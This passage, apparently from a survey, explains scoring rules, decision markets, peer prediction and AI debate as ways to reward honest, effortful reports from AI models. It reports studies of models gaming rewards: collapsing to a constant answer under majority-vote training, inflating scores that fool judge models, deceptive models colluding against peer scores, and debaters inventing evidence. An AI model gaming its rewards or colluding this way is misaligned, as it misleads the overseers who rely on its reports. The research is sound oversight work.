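The mayor learns whether it rains regardless of the decision, and the raised bar also assumes that the designer can score a report even after refusing approval. But often the designer sees only the outcome of the action it takes. In a decision market, for example, forecasters predict the outcome of each possible action, and the designer uses the predictions to choose an action. The designer can't score predictions about the other actions because it never sees their outcomes.

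Suppose a forecaster thinks patch A has a 0.6 chance of working and patch B has a 0.1 chance. The designer will deploy the patch that the forecaster rates more likely to work, and reward the forecaster with the Brier score for that patch's forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the designer deploys A and the forecaster expects a score of 0.76. If the forecaster says that A has no chance, the designer deploys B and never tests the lie about A. The forecaster then expects 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict.

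Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all actions alike solves this problem if the designer always takes the action with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, found a solution that requires some randomness. The designer gives every action at least a small chance of being chosen and divides the score for the chosen action by that chance. An action with a 1% chance is scored one time in a hundred on average, but its score is multiplied by 100, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as if the designer tested every action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

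The designer therefore sometimes has to take an action that looks worse, which may be unacceptable when actions are dangerous. Making such choices rarer creates another problem, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes as highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the designer. It also weakens the incentive to do research. If the rarest action has a 1% chance and every payment must stay between 0 and 1, the designer has to divide all payments by 100, so a check that gained 0.09 then gains 0.0009.

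Randomising also doesn't remove a model's own interest in approval. Dividing by the chance of selection cancels the decision's effect on the score, but Lovén and colleagues point out that the model still gains from being allowed to act.

Some methods avoid randomising but depend on other conditions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* suggests scoring forecasts of a proxy, such as the result of a sandbox test that the developer runs on every patch. This works only as well as the proxy predicts the real outcome. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. Their uncertainty about the final decision replaces the random choice, but the proof requires them to have a common prior.

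If the designer can later observe enough to value every option, it can reward the recommendation rather than the forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommended action by the value it would have produced given the outcome, whether or not the designer followed the advice.

### Selling shares in the decision

Another approach is to ask a single expert which action to take and always follow the advice. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that this can reveal the best action for many kinds of designer, including one who maximises expected value. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer identify which payments make the expert recommend the best action and predict its result honestly.

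They find that the designer can reward the expert for accurately reporting the recommended action's expected value to the designer, but nothing else about its results. If the designer also pays for predicting the exact outcome, the expert will favour predictable actions over good ones. For example, under their version of the Brier score, an action that is certain to turn out badly earns 1, while an action with four equally likely outcomes earns 0.25.

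Payments that work amount to selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a full share pays 1 if a patch works and 0 if it doesn't. The expert can buy any fraction of a share, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the fraction grows. An expert who believes the patch has probability p of working buys until the price reaches p. The fraction bought reveals p, and the expected profit is p²/2, so the expert also wants to recommend the patch with the highest p. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness plus a Brier term, is exactly twice this payment.

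Giving the expert a share rewards research only if the research can improve the decision. With a break-even probability of 0.8, the check in the patch example has no value to the designer, because even a favorable result only raises the belief to 0.8. A check that settled the question would be worth 0.5, and an expert with a 5% share would gain 0.025 from it. The designer may therefore have to give the expert a large share to make expensive research worthwhile.

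With several experts, the designer has to ban bets against the project so that no expert can profit if it fails. An ordinary prediction market pays traders for moving the price towards the truth, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a decision scheme can't generally do this. An expert must earn the same for two findings that imply the same expected value, even if only one changes the designer's decision. The designer can still offer more to experts whose information is likely to be useful, but has to base the amount on the information's expected value before it is reported.

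### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect an event without anyone choosing an action. Suppose depositors react to a published forecast of a bank run, so that a forecast of r makes the chance of a run 0.3 + 0.5r. A forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent, because it leads to a 0.6 chance, and it scores 0.76 on average under the Brier score. But a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and scores 0.80 on average. The forecaster does better by making a run more likely, even though its forecast is then 0.2 too high.

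The designer could ask for a self-consistent forecast, but would need some way to enforce this, since the Brier score here rewards a different forecast. There may also be more than one self-consistent forecast. If depositors run exactly when they expect a run, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both self-consistent, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the harmless forecast of 0.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Making the event easier to predict raises both scores, so it no longer helps either forecaster. In the bank example, if depositors react to the average of the two forecasts, neither forecaster can gain by departing from 0.6 when the other reports it. The same method works for choosing between actions. The designer considers only the most favourable forecast for each action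 and picks the action whose forecast is best. In equilibrium, this is the best action. If one forecaster understates the value of a good patch, its rival can win by forecasting accurately.

The designer needs at least two well-informed forecasters, and because their payments add up to zero, people would need a separate fee to take part. Forecasters who compete over the score can also still share an interest in the decision. Two copies of a model that both value approval could exaggerate by the same amount, and the difference between their scores would stay at zero. Lovén and Tarkoma note that when all reports shift together, their average looks the same as the average of honest reports about a better set of actions.

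## Scoring reports against each other when no answer key exists

The payments so far have depended on an outcome that somebody eventually learns, such as whether a patch worked. For many judgements, nobody ever learns such an outcome. There is no answer key for the quality of an essay, and a developer may have nobody who can verify a long argument by a model that knows the subject better than its judges do. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead scores people's or models' reports against one another.

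### Paying for agreement

The simplest version rewards reviewers for agreeing. Suppose two reviewers examine the patch from the earlier examples, which is again equally likely to work or fail. Each can run the check, which is right four times out of five, and their errors are independent. They each earn 1 if their verdicts match. If both run the check and report honestly, they match 68% of the time (64% when both are right and 4% when both are wrong). If both say "works" without looking, they match every time and avoid the effort of checking. Neither gains by checking instead, because a reviewer who checks will match a partner who always says "works" only half the time.

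Models in training can learn the same shortcut. Some developers without an answer key sample several answers from a model and reward those that match the majority. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned from this reward to answer "0" to any science question. On a problem about a sugar solution, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0, and it earned the full reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this kind of reward rose suddenly as accuracy on held-out tests collapsed.

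Encouraging variety only partly helps. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if the developer adds it before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, but not afterwards. It also proves that a method that treats all answers alike can't change their order of popularity, so the right answer may survive among the samples but won't overtake a wrong majority. Still, majority rewards sometimes work about as well as verified ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why, and describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

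### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) remove the reward for agreement that doesn't depend on the task by giving each reviewer several tasks. A reviewer earns 1 for matching its partner on a shared task, minus an estimate of how often the two would match by chance. The designer estimates this by comparing the reviewer's verdict on one task with the partner's verdict on a different task. Two reviewers who always say "works" match both on the shared task and across different tasks, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

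If half of all patches work and a check costs 0.10, the expected payments per patch are these:

| Reviewer | Partner | Match on the same patch | Match by chance | Reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, reports honestly | Checks, reports honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Always says "works" | Checks, reports honestly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, reports the opposite | Checks, reports honestly | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
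| Checks, reports honestly | Always says "works" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Always says "works" | Always says "works" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In general, if a check is right with probability p and a share h of patches work, two honest reviewers each earn

2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h).

(The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2.)

An answer key would give a stronger incentive. Checking raises the reviewer's expected payment by 0.30 when the designer can pay for correct verdicts, but by only 0.18 when the reviewer has to match a partner who is wrong a fifth of the time. The peer payments also run from −1 to 1. If they are rescaled to a range of 1, the gain falls to 0.09, which is less than the 0.10 cost of the check. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that the designer can scale the payments up until they cover the effort. If 99% of patches work, the gain under the original payments is only about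 0.007, so they would have to be at least 14 times as large to cover the check.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by being the only one to change strategy. They also prove that no reviewer earns more in any other equilibrium. Both results hold even if reviewers differ in skill and treat each task differently. But there are other equilibria. If everyone always says "works", nobody has a reason to start checking, and two reviewers who both reverse their verdicts earn the same 0.18 as two honest ones.

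Adding a small chance that the partner is a trusted rater, who reports honestly and does better than guessing, makes honest work essentially the only equilibrium, but the incentive to do that work can still be tiny. If the partner has a 1% chance of being a trusted rater with 80% accuracy and otherwise always says "works", checking raises the expected payment by 0.0018, and the designer has to multiply the payments by more than 50 to make checking worth the effort.

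### Mutual information

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) describes this payment as a measure of mutual information, which is how much one report reveals about another. In the patch example, independent verdicts would produce each of the four possible pairs with probability 0.25. Two honest reviewers produce each matching pair with probability 0.34 and each mismatched pair with probability 0.16. Each of these probabilities differs from 0.25 by 0.09, and half the sum of the four differences is 0.18, the reward in the table.

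Mutual information is a useful basis for a score because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It implies that changing a report without learning more about the question can't increase the report's mutual information with another person's report. Deleting half the findings or adding filler therefore can't raise the ideal score. If a reviewer runs the check but replaces a quarter of the results with coin flips, its reward drops from 0.18 to 0.135.

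As under a proper scoring rule, extra research never lowers the ideal score, but it may not raise it enough to be worthwhile. The inequality also doesn't guarantee honesty by itself, because a reviewer who always reverses its verdicts gives as much information as an honest one to anyone who knows about the reversal.

The ideal score also requires knowing how likely each pair of reports is. For yes-or-no verdicts, the designer can estimate this by counting how often each pair occurs. Almost every pair of written reviews is unique, so recent methods use language models to estimate the probabilities.

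### A weak model as the expert

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply this idea to the answers of language models. Each round has three roles. The source is the model being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model that predicts the target's answer. The source earns

log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

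using the expert's probabilities. Every participant takes its turn as source and as target, and the experts earn a log score for their predictions.

In the earlier example of the two patch reviewers, suppose an expert knows how reliable they are. Before seeing the source's verdict, the expert gives each possible verdict from the target a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, it gives a matching verdict 0.68 and the opposite verdict 0.32. The source scores 0.31 if the target matches and -0.45 if it doesn't, for an average of about 0.07. A source that always says "works" gives the expert no information, so it scores 0.

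The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior over everyone's answers. Honest reporting by all of them is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. Another theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they are drawn independently from the same population and the differences are limited. In that case, with enough participants and experts, nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount by being the only one to report dishonestly. Both theorems assume that participants already have their answers, so neither shows whether the score would be enough to justify the effort of working one out.

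Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas for their training experiment and set the answer keys aside. They damaged an 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of the original model, one instructed to deceive, then supplied answers for scoring, with a 135-million-parameter model as the only expert. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on grades from a judge model, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on undamaged models, so the experiment is better evidence that the method undoes deception than that it produces more careful work.

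Qiu and colleagues also compared how well judge models and peer scores separate honest from deceptive answers. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores separated the answers better as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times as large as the expert. This is probably because a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies heavily on the source's answer, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. The same pattern appeared with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback.

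Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues compared scores with the correctness of individual answers, the correlations depended strongly on the size of the expert or judge:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
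| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low. Averages over whole subjects had correlations of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer who wants to reward correct answers can't pick just any small model as the expert and trust the scores.

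### Written reports and low effort

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested methods for scoring written reports on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Each method compares a report with a reference report on the same task. They checked whether scores fell, as they should, when they made reports worse in ways that imitate low effort, such as deleting every other sentence or writing a review from a paper's abstract alone. They also checked whether they could inflate scores without adding content, by rephrasing a report, appending empty sentences, or making its opinions stronger or vaguer.

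One method, GEM, uses the same difference of log probabilities as Qiu and colleagues, with the reference as the target. Another, TVD-MI, asks a language model whether the report and a reference describe the same item, once with the matching reference and once with a reference from an unrelated task. Xu and colleagues' new method splits each reference into separate claims and asks a model which of them the report supports. If a review supports seven of ten claims in the matching reference and two of ten in an unrelated one, it scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Vague praise that would fit any paper scores low because it supports about the same share of claims in both references.

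| Method | Correlation with human ratings (four datasets) | Low-effort tests failed, of 37 | Inflation tests failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI (whole reports) | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
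| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The judge models agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to fool. The claim-by-claim method used Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that failed 20 inflation tests as a judge, so the difference comes from what the model was asked. TVD-MI failed no inflation tests, but this is less impressive given that it also missed 15 of the 37 low-effort changes, since a score that barely reacts to any change is hard to inflate.

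Xu and colleagues explain that the inequality gives only approximate protection here because the score is an estimate of mutual information. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, including on manipulated text, then a manipulation can raise the score by at most 2ε on average. Nobody knows ε for text that a model has optimised against the score. The experiments used fixed manipulations, and Xu and colleagues suggest letting an adversary search for new ones. Five of the seven datasets also used a trusted reference, so they didn't test the harder case where the reference's writer may have been lazy too.

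### When everyone follows a cheap cue

The subtraction in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works if a reviewer who makes no effort can only guess. But a glance at an essay reveals its length and grammar, and *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows how badly this undermines the rule. Suppose half of all patches are long, and both reviewers approve only the long ones. They always match on the same patch and match half the time across different patches, so each earns 0.5, even if length is unrelated to whether a patch works. This takes no effort and earns them nearly three times the 0.18 they would get by checking.

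No cleverer formula can rule this out if it uses only the reports and has to work without knowing how the reviewers' information is distributed. Imagine a free cue that produces exactly the same pattern of agreement as honest checking. The formula has to pay the same for both, and reviewers who follow the cue save the cost of the check. Gao and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any such formula, there are situations in which everyone prefers to follow the cue. (A prediction market that settles on later reports instead of outcomes can have the same problem.)

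Kong and Schoenebeck reply that the designer can pay separately for information beyond the cues that take little effort to notice. They assume that anyone who does the careful work also knows what a careless person would say. For example, most people say Florida when asked which US state is closest to Africa. An expert knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida. The expert can therefore report both answers, and the designer can pay for the information that a guess wouldn't contain.

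In the worked example, evaluators can judge essays by length, writing or actual quality. Reading for quality, as well as noting length and writing, raises an evaluator's total mutual information with a peer only from 0.9190 to 0.9305, which gives little incentive to read. If the payment counts only what the reports reveal about quality beyond length and writing, a careful reader scores 0.0115 and a skimmer 0.0041. The careful reader now scores almost three times as much, but both amounts are tiny. Given the effort assumed in the example, the cheapest scheme multiplies this part of the score by 424 and persuades only the two most efficient of ten evaluators to read properly. The designer also has to know which cues take little effort to judge, or collect enough reports to learn them.

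The low-effort tests point to the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues' claim-by-claim method failed in three cases, all involving reports written from superficial material, such as the opening of a news story. Judge models did worse on these reports and often preferred them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored medical answers 1.18 standard deviations higher when they were written from the question alone, though some of those answers may have been good.

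### Shared errors and collusion

Language models may agree on something false even without a visible cue. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected from random errors. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

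Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, shared errors can cause a model's reward to fall when it becomes more accurate. Suppose two models each judge 80% of patches correctly and make exactly the same mistakes. They always match, so each receives a reward of 0.5. If one becomes perfectly accurate, it matches the other only 80% of the time and its reward falls to 0.30. Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

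Qiu and colleagues' score can in principle do better than a vote, because a source that understands a question may also help the expert predict other models' mistakes. They found similar results when the participants came from different model families, and when honest and deceptive models were equally numerous. But their theorem for differing priors requires a large and varied pool, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that variety is scarce. The theorems also concern only honesty, so if every model believes the same falsehood, honest reports will repeat it.

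The theorems of Qiu and colleagues cover only a participant who deviates alone, so they don't rule out collusion. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive models scored better when there were two or three of them. A much smaller expert did better in the same test, and a deceptive model would on the whole have raised its score by switching to honesty, even when most participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues treat this as a first result and leave guarantees against collusion to later work. Copies of one model may be especially hard to guard against, since they could settle on the same lie without communicating.

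### Occasional checks against the truth

A designer who can get trusted verdicts on some of the tasks has a way out. Gao and colleagues consider checking each report with some probability, paying for agreement with the trusted verdict when there is one and a flat amount otherwise. A reviewer will do the work if

probability of a check × extra payment from working = cost of working.

At this probability the reviewer is indifferent between working and not working, and at any higher probability working is worthwhile. In the patch example, suppose the trusted verdict is always right and matching it pays 1. Running the check then raises the reviewer's expected payment by 0.30 on each examined report, so if the check costs 0.10, the designer must examine a third of the reports. Payments ten times as large would cut this to one in thirty. The other reviewers' choices make no difference, so reviewers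 have nothing to coordinate on.

Gao and colleagues prove that replacing the flat amount with peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed when, leaving aside checks and effort, the free cue pays reviewers better than the truth. In that case, the peer payments reward the behaviour that the checks are meant to discourage. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and patch length as the cue, the designer has to check just over two thirds of the reports before honest work pays everyone better than following the cue. This is consistent with Dasgupta and Ghosh's result that a small chance of a trusted rater is enough, because their reviewers have no cue to share.

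The comparison counts only the trusted verdicts and ignores what the designer spends on payments, so it suits grades or a model's reward better than wages. Someone must also be able to supply those verdicts, by examining the work afterwards or planting test items with known answers. The instructors in a large university class were able to do this, and a flat-pay scheme worked well there over three years.

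People may be unable to check the answers to the hardest questions they ask AI systems. Checks on easier questions are still useful for choosing the method. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying out several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, and Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for each model it grades. In both cases, the developer has to assume that the models behave the same way on questions that people can't check.

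## Debate as a way to pay for evidence on both sides

Debate also works without an answer key, because it rewards each side according to the judge's verdict. Economists studied this kind of incentive long before anyone proposed it for AI. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that courts and governments that want the truth hire people to argue for one side partly because such people can be easier to motivate than people who work for neither side.

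### One investigator or two advocates

Suppose a council can raise, lower or keep a speed limit. There may be evidence for raising it and, independently, evidence for lowering it. The council wants to change the limit only if the evidence points one way, so it keeps the limit if it sees evidence on both sides or none at all.

In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), nobody can observe how hard a researcher searches. The council can see the evidence but can't write a contract that depends on it, so pay can depend only on the decision. Payments can't be negative, and researchers can't forge or hide evidence.

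Let each search cost 1 and succeed with probability x = 0.3. First, the council hires one neutral investigator, who gets a prize if the limit changes in either direction. (Paying for an unchanged limit would reward doing nothing.) One search leads to a change with probability x. A second search, on the other side, helps if the first one failed but cancels it if it succeeded, so it raises the chance of a change by only

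x(1 − x) − x² = x(1 − 2x) = 0.12.

The prize therefore has to be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3. If the investigator does both searches, the limit changes 42% of the time, so the investigator earns 3.5 on average for work that costs 2, a surplus of 1.5. The council has to pay this much because it can't tell an investigator who found evidence on both sides from one who found nothing.

Suppose the council hires two advocates instead. One gets a prize only if the limit goes up, and the other only if it goes down. An advocate wins the prize if their search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has probability x(1 − x) = 0.21. A prize of about 4.8 is enough, because each advocate then earns 1 on average, which equals the cost of the search.

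| Chance that a search succeeds | Prize for a neutral investigator | Investigator's surplus | Prize for each advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 11.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | No prize works | – | 4.2 |

The surplus is 2x/(1 − 2x), so it grows as searching gets more reliable. When x is 0.5 or more, a second search is at least as likely to lose the prize as to win it, so no prize makes the neutral investigator search both sides. These figures are optimistic because they assume the investigator commits to both searches in advance. If it can see the first result before starting the second search, it will stop as soon as it finds something, whatever x is.

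All of this assumes the council can't pay for evidence directly. If it could pay 3.3 for each piece, one investigator would search both sides and keep no surplus. Courts may be unable to enforce such a contract, but AI developers don't need them to. Developers have a reason to use advocates only when their judge can compare two cases but can't reliably score each piece of evidence.

### When one side finds something first

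Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. An advocate whose opponent finds evidence in the first period can no longer win. The best it can do is find evidence of its own, which would force the council to keep the limit, so it will stop searching unless that outcome pays something.

Suppose evidence for each side exists with probability 0.5, and a search finds existing evidence 60% of the time. The first search succeeds with probability 0.3, but after a failure the second succeeds with probability 0.17. The cheapest contract that keeps both advocates searching pays 11.7 for a win, 5.8 if the limit stays the same, and nothing for a loss. Each advocate then earns 5.8 on average for work that costs 1.7. Most of that surplus arises because the contract also pays for an unchanged limit when neither side has found anything.

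The council pays less if the advocates take turns searching. It can then offer the second advocate a prize for a draw if the first found evidence, or for a win if the first found none. Neither advocate keeps a surplus, but each side gets only one period of search, which uncovers existing evidence 60% of the time instead of 84%. Giving each side two periods restores the 84% rate and leaves each advocate a surplus of only 0.75, but the council waits twice as long for its decision.

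### Opponents who hide evidence

An advocate who looks only for evidence that helps its own side has no reason to hide what it finds. But people often can't tell in advance which side a search will help. A lawyer who interviews a witness may hear something that damages the client, and will keep quiet about it.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find that an opponent can weaken the incentive for experts of this kind to search. In the earlier example, a patch is equally likely to work or fail. Suppose an expert's payoff is the judge's final belief that the patch works. The expert's search settles the question half the time and finds nothing otherwise, and the expert shows good news but hides bad news. The judge knows this, so silence lowers the judge's belief from 1/2 to 1/3. Proof that the patch works would raise it to 1, a gain of 2/3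 over staying silent.

Adding an opponent with the same abilities who shows only failures lowers the value of searching for the first expert from 0.167 to 0.125. If the patch works, the opponent has no failure to show, and its silence counts in the first expert's favour. When both are silent, the judge's belief is 1/2, so proof gains the first expert only 1/2. Searching produces that gain a quarter of the time, because the patch works half the time and a search then succeeds half the time.

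Kartik and colleagues prove that this happens whenever experts' payoffs rise linearly with the decision maker's belief. Each expert searches less when others search more, whichever side they are on, and the decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. The result is consistent with Dewatripont and Tirole, whose decision maker can commit to prizes large enough to offset an opponent's effect on each expert's search. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the experts already care about the verdict, and the decision maker simply believes what the evidence supports.

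Disagreement can also make a single adviser work harder. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) consider an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts from a different belief. Suppose a manager expects a project to finish on time and the adviser expects it to be 10 days late. Both would give a study's estimate 80% of the weight and their own expectation the rest, so the study would shrink the error the adviser sees in the manager's plan from 10 days to 2. If the loss from an error is its square, the disagreement adds 100 − 4 = 96 to the study's value to the adviser, provided the adviser shares the result.

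The adviser has a second reason to search, because the manager will suspect it of hiding something if it comes back with nothing. The drawback is that the adviser will sometimes hide what it finds. Che and Kartik show that the manager should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little, since a small disagreement causes almost no concealment. Letting the adviser decide would remove both reasons to search.

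A difference in preferences has no such clear benefit. An adviser who shares the manager's expectations but wants the schedule padded by 10 days can't expect an honest study to move the schedule in its favour on average. In AI debate, the debaters are often two copies of one model. Assigning them opposite sides gives them opposite goals without giving them different beliefs, so the reward has to supply their motive to search for evidence.

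### Win-or-lose rewards for AI debaters

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on a debate game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common version, a debater gets a reward r between 0 and 1, depending on how strongly the judge favours it, and its opponent gets 1 − r. A draw gives each one half, so a complete win is worth twice as much as a draw and a complete loss is worth nothing, as in the contract that keeps both advocates searching for two periods.

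Under this reward, finding evidence adds half a point whatever the opponent has found, because it turns a loss into a draw or a draw into a win. With x = 0.3, a search gains 0.15. If a win earned 1 and a draw earned nothing, a search would gain 0.21 if the opponent is also searching, but nothing once the opponent has found evidence. For a neutral investigator with the same reward range, the second search gains 0.12. The surplus that costs the council money hardly matters in training, since reward is free to the developer. What matters is whether the gain from a search exceeds the charge for tokens and tool calls.

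This calculation assumes a judge who reacts only to real evidence. Language models can make up a quotation, and a judge may believe it. Debate can also fail when the judge ignores the arguments, as Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Debaters then have no reason to make informative arguments, and the judge is right to ignore uninformative ones. In that equilibrium, debaters gain nothing by searching for evidence. Competition alone therefore can't guarantee that debate improves on what the judge already knows.

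Chen and colleagues also had pairs of models debate whether another model's answer contained a mistake. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, and the transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims. Asking the debaters to cooperate worked better. But the cooperative objective in their theory is how much information a message gives about the right answer. A developer without an answer key can't measure that, so it is hard to turn into a reward.

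### Rules for choosing the winner

Most formal work on AI debate leaves out the cost of searching. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, assume that both debaters already know all the facts and that the judge has patience for only a limited number of them. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater can reveal N, either one can lay out everything that matters, so the truth wins. (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) belongs to a line of work that seeks worst-case guarantees for harder problems.)

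In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask what a judge can do when the better side has more evidence but the judge has no time to look at it all. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or hurt productivity. One economist has 32 supporting historical cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which and can check only four from each. Both can easily supply four valid cases, so asking for them doesn't show the politician who has more.

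The solution is to reward some sets of cases over others for arbitrary reasons, such as the number of letters in a country's name. The economist with more cases is more likely to have a set that earns the reward, because there are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and 70 ways to choose four from 8.

Suppose first that each economist knows what evidence the other has. Before the debate, the politician highlights each possible set of four with a probability of about 0.45%, separately for each economist. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted, and coin flips announced in advance decide between any two highlighted sets. The weaker side has 0.3 highlighted sets on average, and the stronger side has about 162. Even if the weaker side has one, the stronger side almost certainly has one that beats it. Heckett and Conitzer show that the politician can reduce the chance of choosing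 the wrong economist to at most 0.000035.

If the economists don't know each other's evidence, the politician can instead rank all possible sets at random, again separately for each economist, and announce the ranking. Whoever submits the higher-ranked set wins. If the better side has m possible sets and the worse side has n, the worse side wins with probability n/(m + n). In the example this is 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist submitted only one case, it would be 8/40, or 20%, so asking for a few more cases makes the worse side much less likely to win.

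As the better side's advantage grows, the error can fall faster than any power of n/m if the debaters know each other's evidence. If they don't, it falls roughly in proportion to n/m, and Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which no rule can get it below n/(2m).

Their model assumes that finding evidence takes no effort, but the random ranking would also reward searching. If both sides have 8 cases and one finds a ninth before it learns the ranking, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. A rule that only required four valid cases would give it no reason to look for a fifth. The politician still checks just eight cases in total, so the debaters search more without adding to the politician's work.

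The rule depends on the better side having more evidence that survives a check. A false claim backed by many plausible arguments would do well if the judge couldn't tell that the arguments were bad. Finding the best rule is also hard in general, since even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete. The full table of outcomes for the politician's problem has about 65 million rows and as many columns.

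### How judges use a critic

The experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. The judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic.

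They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked, one-sided argument | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
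| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, and the first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. That is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for a bad answer.

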